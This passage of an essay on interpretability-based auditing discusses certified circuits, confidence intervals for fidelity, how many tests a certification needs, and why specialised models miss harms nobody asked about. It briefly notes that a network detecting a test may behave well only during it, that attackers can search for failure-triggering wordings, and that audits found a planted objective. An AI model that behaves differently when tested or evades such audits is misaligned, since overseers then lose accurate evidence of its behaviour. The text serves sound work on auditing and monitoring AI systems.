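added, removed or replaced examples, with 99.9% confidence. For their main experiments on images, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, which gives r = 1. The guarantee therefore covers a change to just one example, though larger sets of examples allowed values of r up to 59.

The method works on larger networks, including GPT-2 small and standard image classifiers, and takes about 2.4 times as long as a single search. On three language tasks, it removed 38% to 75% of the edges from ordinary circuits without reducing their accuracy on familiar prompts.

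But a stable circuit is not necessarily faithful to the network. On a set of difficult photographs, the full image network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. Each circuit was for one type of object, and Anani and colleagues tested it only on photographs of that object, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles. They count the higher accuracy as a success, but it is a failure if the circuits are supposed to agree with the network, because the circuits and the network must have given different answers on at least 87% of the photographs.

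*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for average agreement under interventions. Researchers specify how they choose the inputs and interventions, and the interval applies to that method of choosing. It stays valid even if they check the results repeatedly and stop when they like.

Asiaee simplified a 512-unit layer in a network that reads handwritten digits, and the best simplified version kept 256 units. When each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped with its value on another image, this version agreed with the network 99% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement above 90%. When the chance of a swap was 50%, agreement fell to 69%, and no simplified version could be certified at 90%. The network and the simplified model were the same in both tests, so the drop in agreement came entirely from the higher chance of a swap.

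Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task of supplying the right name in a sentence. The circuits restored 96–97% of the behaviour on average, and certifying that they restored at least 90% took 102 to 118 runs. Asiaee notes that the intervals do not establish whether the chosen score captures the real mechanism.

### How many tests are enough

To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a team needs 299 independent random tests without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

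With ten queries, the 5% allowance for error has to cover ten possible mistakes. Splitting it equally leaves 0.5% for each query, so each one needs more tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests for one query | Tests for each of ten queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |

At the 1% level, ten queries with separate inputs need 5,280 tests in all. This is practical if each test is one run of the network, but much less so if each is an hour-long task that a person has to grade.

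These numbers apply only if every test passes. A team that wants to allow for one failure has to plan 473 tests instead of 299. Refinement also requires more testing, because a refitted model is a new model and needs new tests. If a team keeps refining until some version passes, that version has more chances to pass by luck. A team that plans for up to five rounds and splits its accepted chance of error evenly among them needs 459 tests in each round.

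Random tests provide little evidence about rare inputs. If the network behaves differently on one prompt in a million, 2,995 random prompts have only a 0.3% chance of including such a case. The tests provide even less evidence about attackers, who can search for a wording that works and send it repeatedly, so a failure that almost never appears in testing could be common in use. The circuits for images, for example, passed on the sampled inputs, but most of them failed on some nearby input.

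A deliberate search for failures is better at finding such cases, but it makes the failure rate harder to estimate. Asiaee addresses this by drawing some tests from suspected weak spots and giving them less weight in the average. This can find failures sooner, but for one accurate model it raised the number of runs needed for certification from 64 to 131. A search that finds nothing doesn't establish a failure rate unless it covers every case, as a verifier does within its region.

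### The problem of unasked questions

The main objection to specialised models is that they cannot reveal a danger nobody asked about. The company's model of file deletion does not show whether the agent also copies customer data to an outside server. It may even leave out the activations that would show this, because they do not affect deletions. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a network, and a company with ten certified models might well make that mistake.

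The objection is strongest for harms that nobody has thought of. It is weaker for unexpected causes of a known harm, because a specialised model can reveal them. The company did not suspect that a note in the project could lead to deletions, but it found out because it was looking for anything that caused them. This is a good reason to write queries about outcomes without specifying the mechanism.

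General-purpose models also favor some signals over others. A dictionary trained to reconstruct activations, for example, tends to lose weak and rare ones. But a researcher browsing a dictionary is much more likely to notice something unexpected than one using a model of file deletion.

One reply is therefore to use broad tools to suggest questions and specialised models to answer them. A tool that only suggests questions doesn't need to be very faithful, since a false lead wastes some time but does little other harm. Researchers have already used dictionaries this way. The DeepMind team found a flaw in its data on harmful prompts by following up on one feature, and dictionary features were among the tools that helped teams find a planted objective. However, researchers can't get leads from features that are missing from the dictionary.

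Another reply is to build several specialised models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose the deletion model and a separate model of how the agent follows instructions both contain the variable "the user gave permission". If they give it different values on some prompt, at least one of them is wrong there, and somebody should look at that prompt. This only works where two models represent the same thing. Agreement is also weak evidence that the models are right if researchers fitted both to the same data, because both may then leave out the same things.

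The third reply is to test the full network directly. This avoids the errors of simplified models, and people who read the outputs may notice harms they had not thought of. But direct tests also miss rare triggers, and a network that detects a test may behave well only during the test.

These replies only partly answer the objection, because a danger could escape all three methods. But they show that a specialised model need not be the whole audit. It can give a reliable answer to a question somebody has already asked, but it would be a mistake to rely on it to find out which questions to ask.

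### What specialised models lose

Ten specialised models require ten fits and ten searches for counterexamples. The team can record the network's activations once and use them for every fit, but it has to run most interventions separately for each query. Proofs take even longer. In the small network for everyday objects, finding one circuit took about 50 minutes on average with a guarantee over inputs, and about 90 minutes with a guarantee over activations outside the circuit.

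The models may also contradict one another. Two of them could give the same neuron different meanings, as the competing interpretations of the XOR network did. This is harmless while people use each model only for its own question, but it causes problems when they act on one of them. Suppose the company switches off a neuron because the deletion model links it to unwanted deletions. If the neuron also contributes to refusals, the deletion model won't show that switching it off affects them, because its builders had no reason to include refusals. The company would have to check the change on the full network or against every other model it has.

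Specialised models are also hard to reuse. A dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, but researchers can try it on a new question the same day, even if it turns out to do badly. A model built only for file deletion gives them nothing to try on a new question. Updating the agent also takes it outside the range in which the team tested the old model. The team can still run the query, test inputs and counterexamples on the new version before deciding whether the old model needs refitting.
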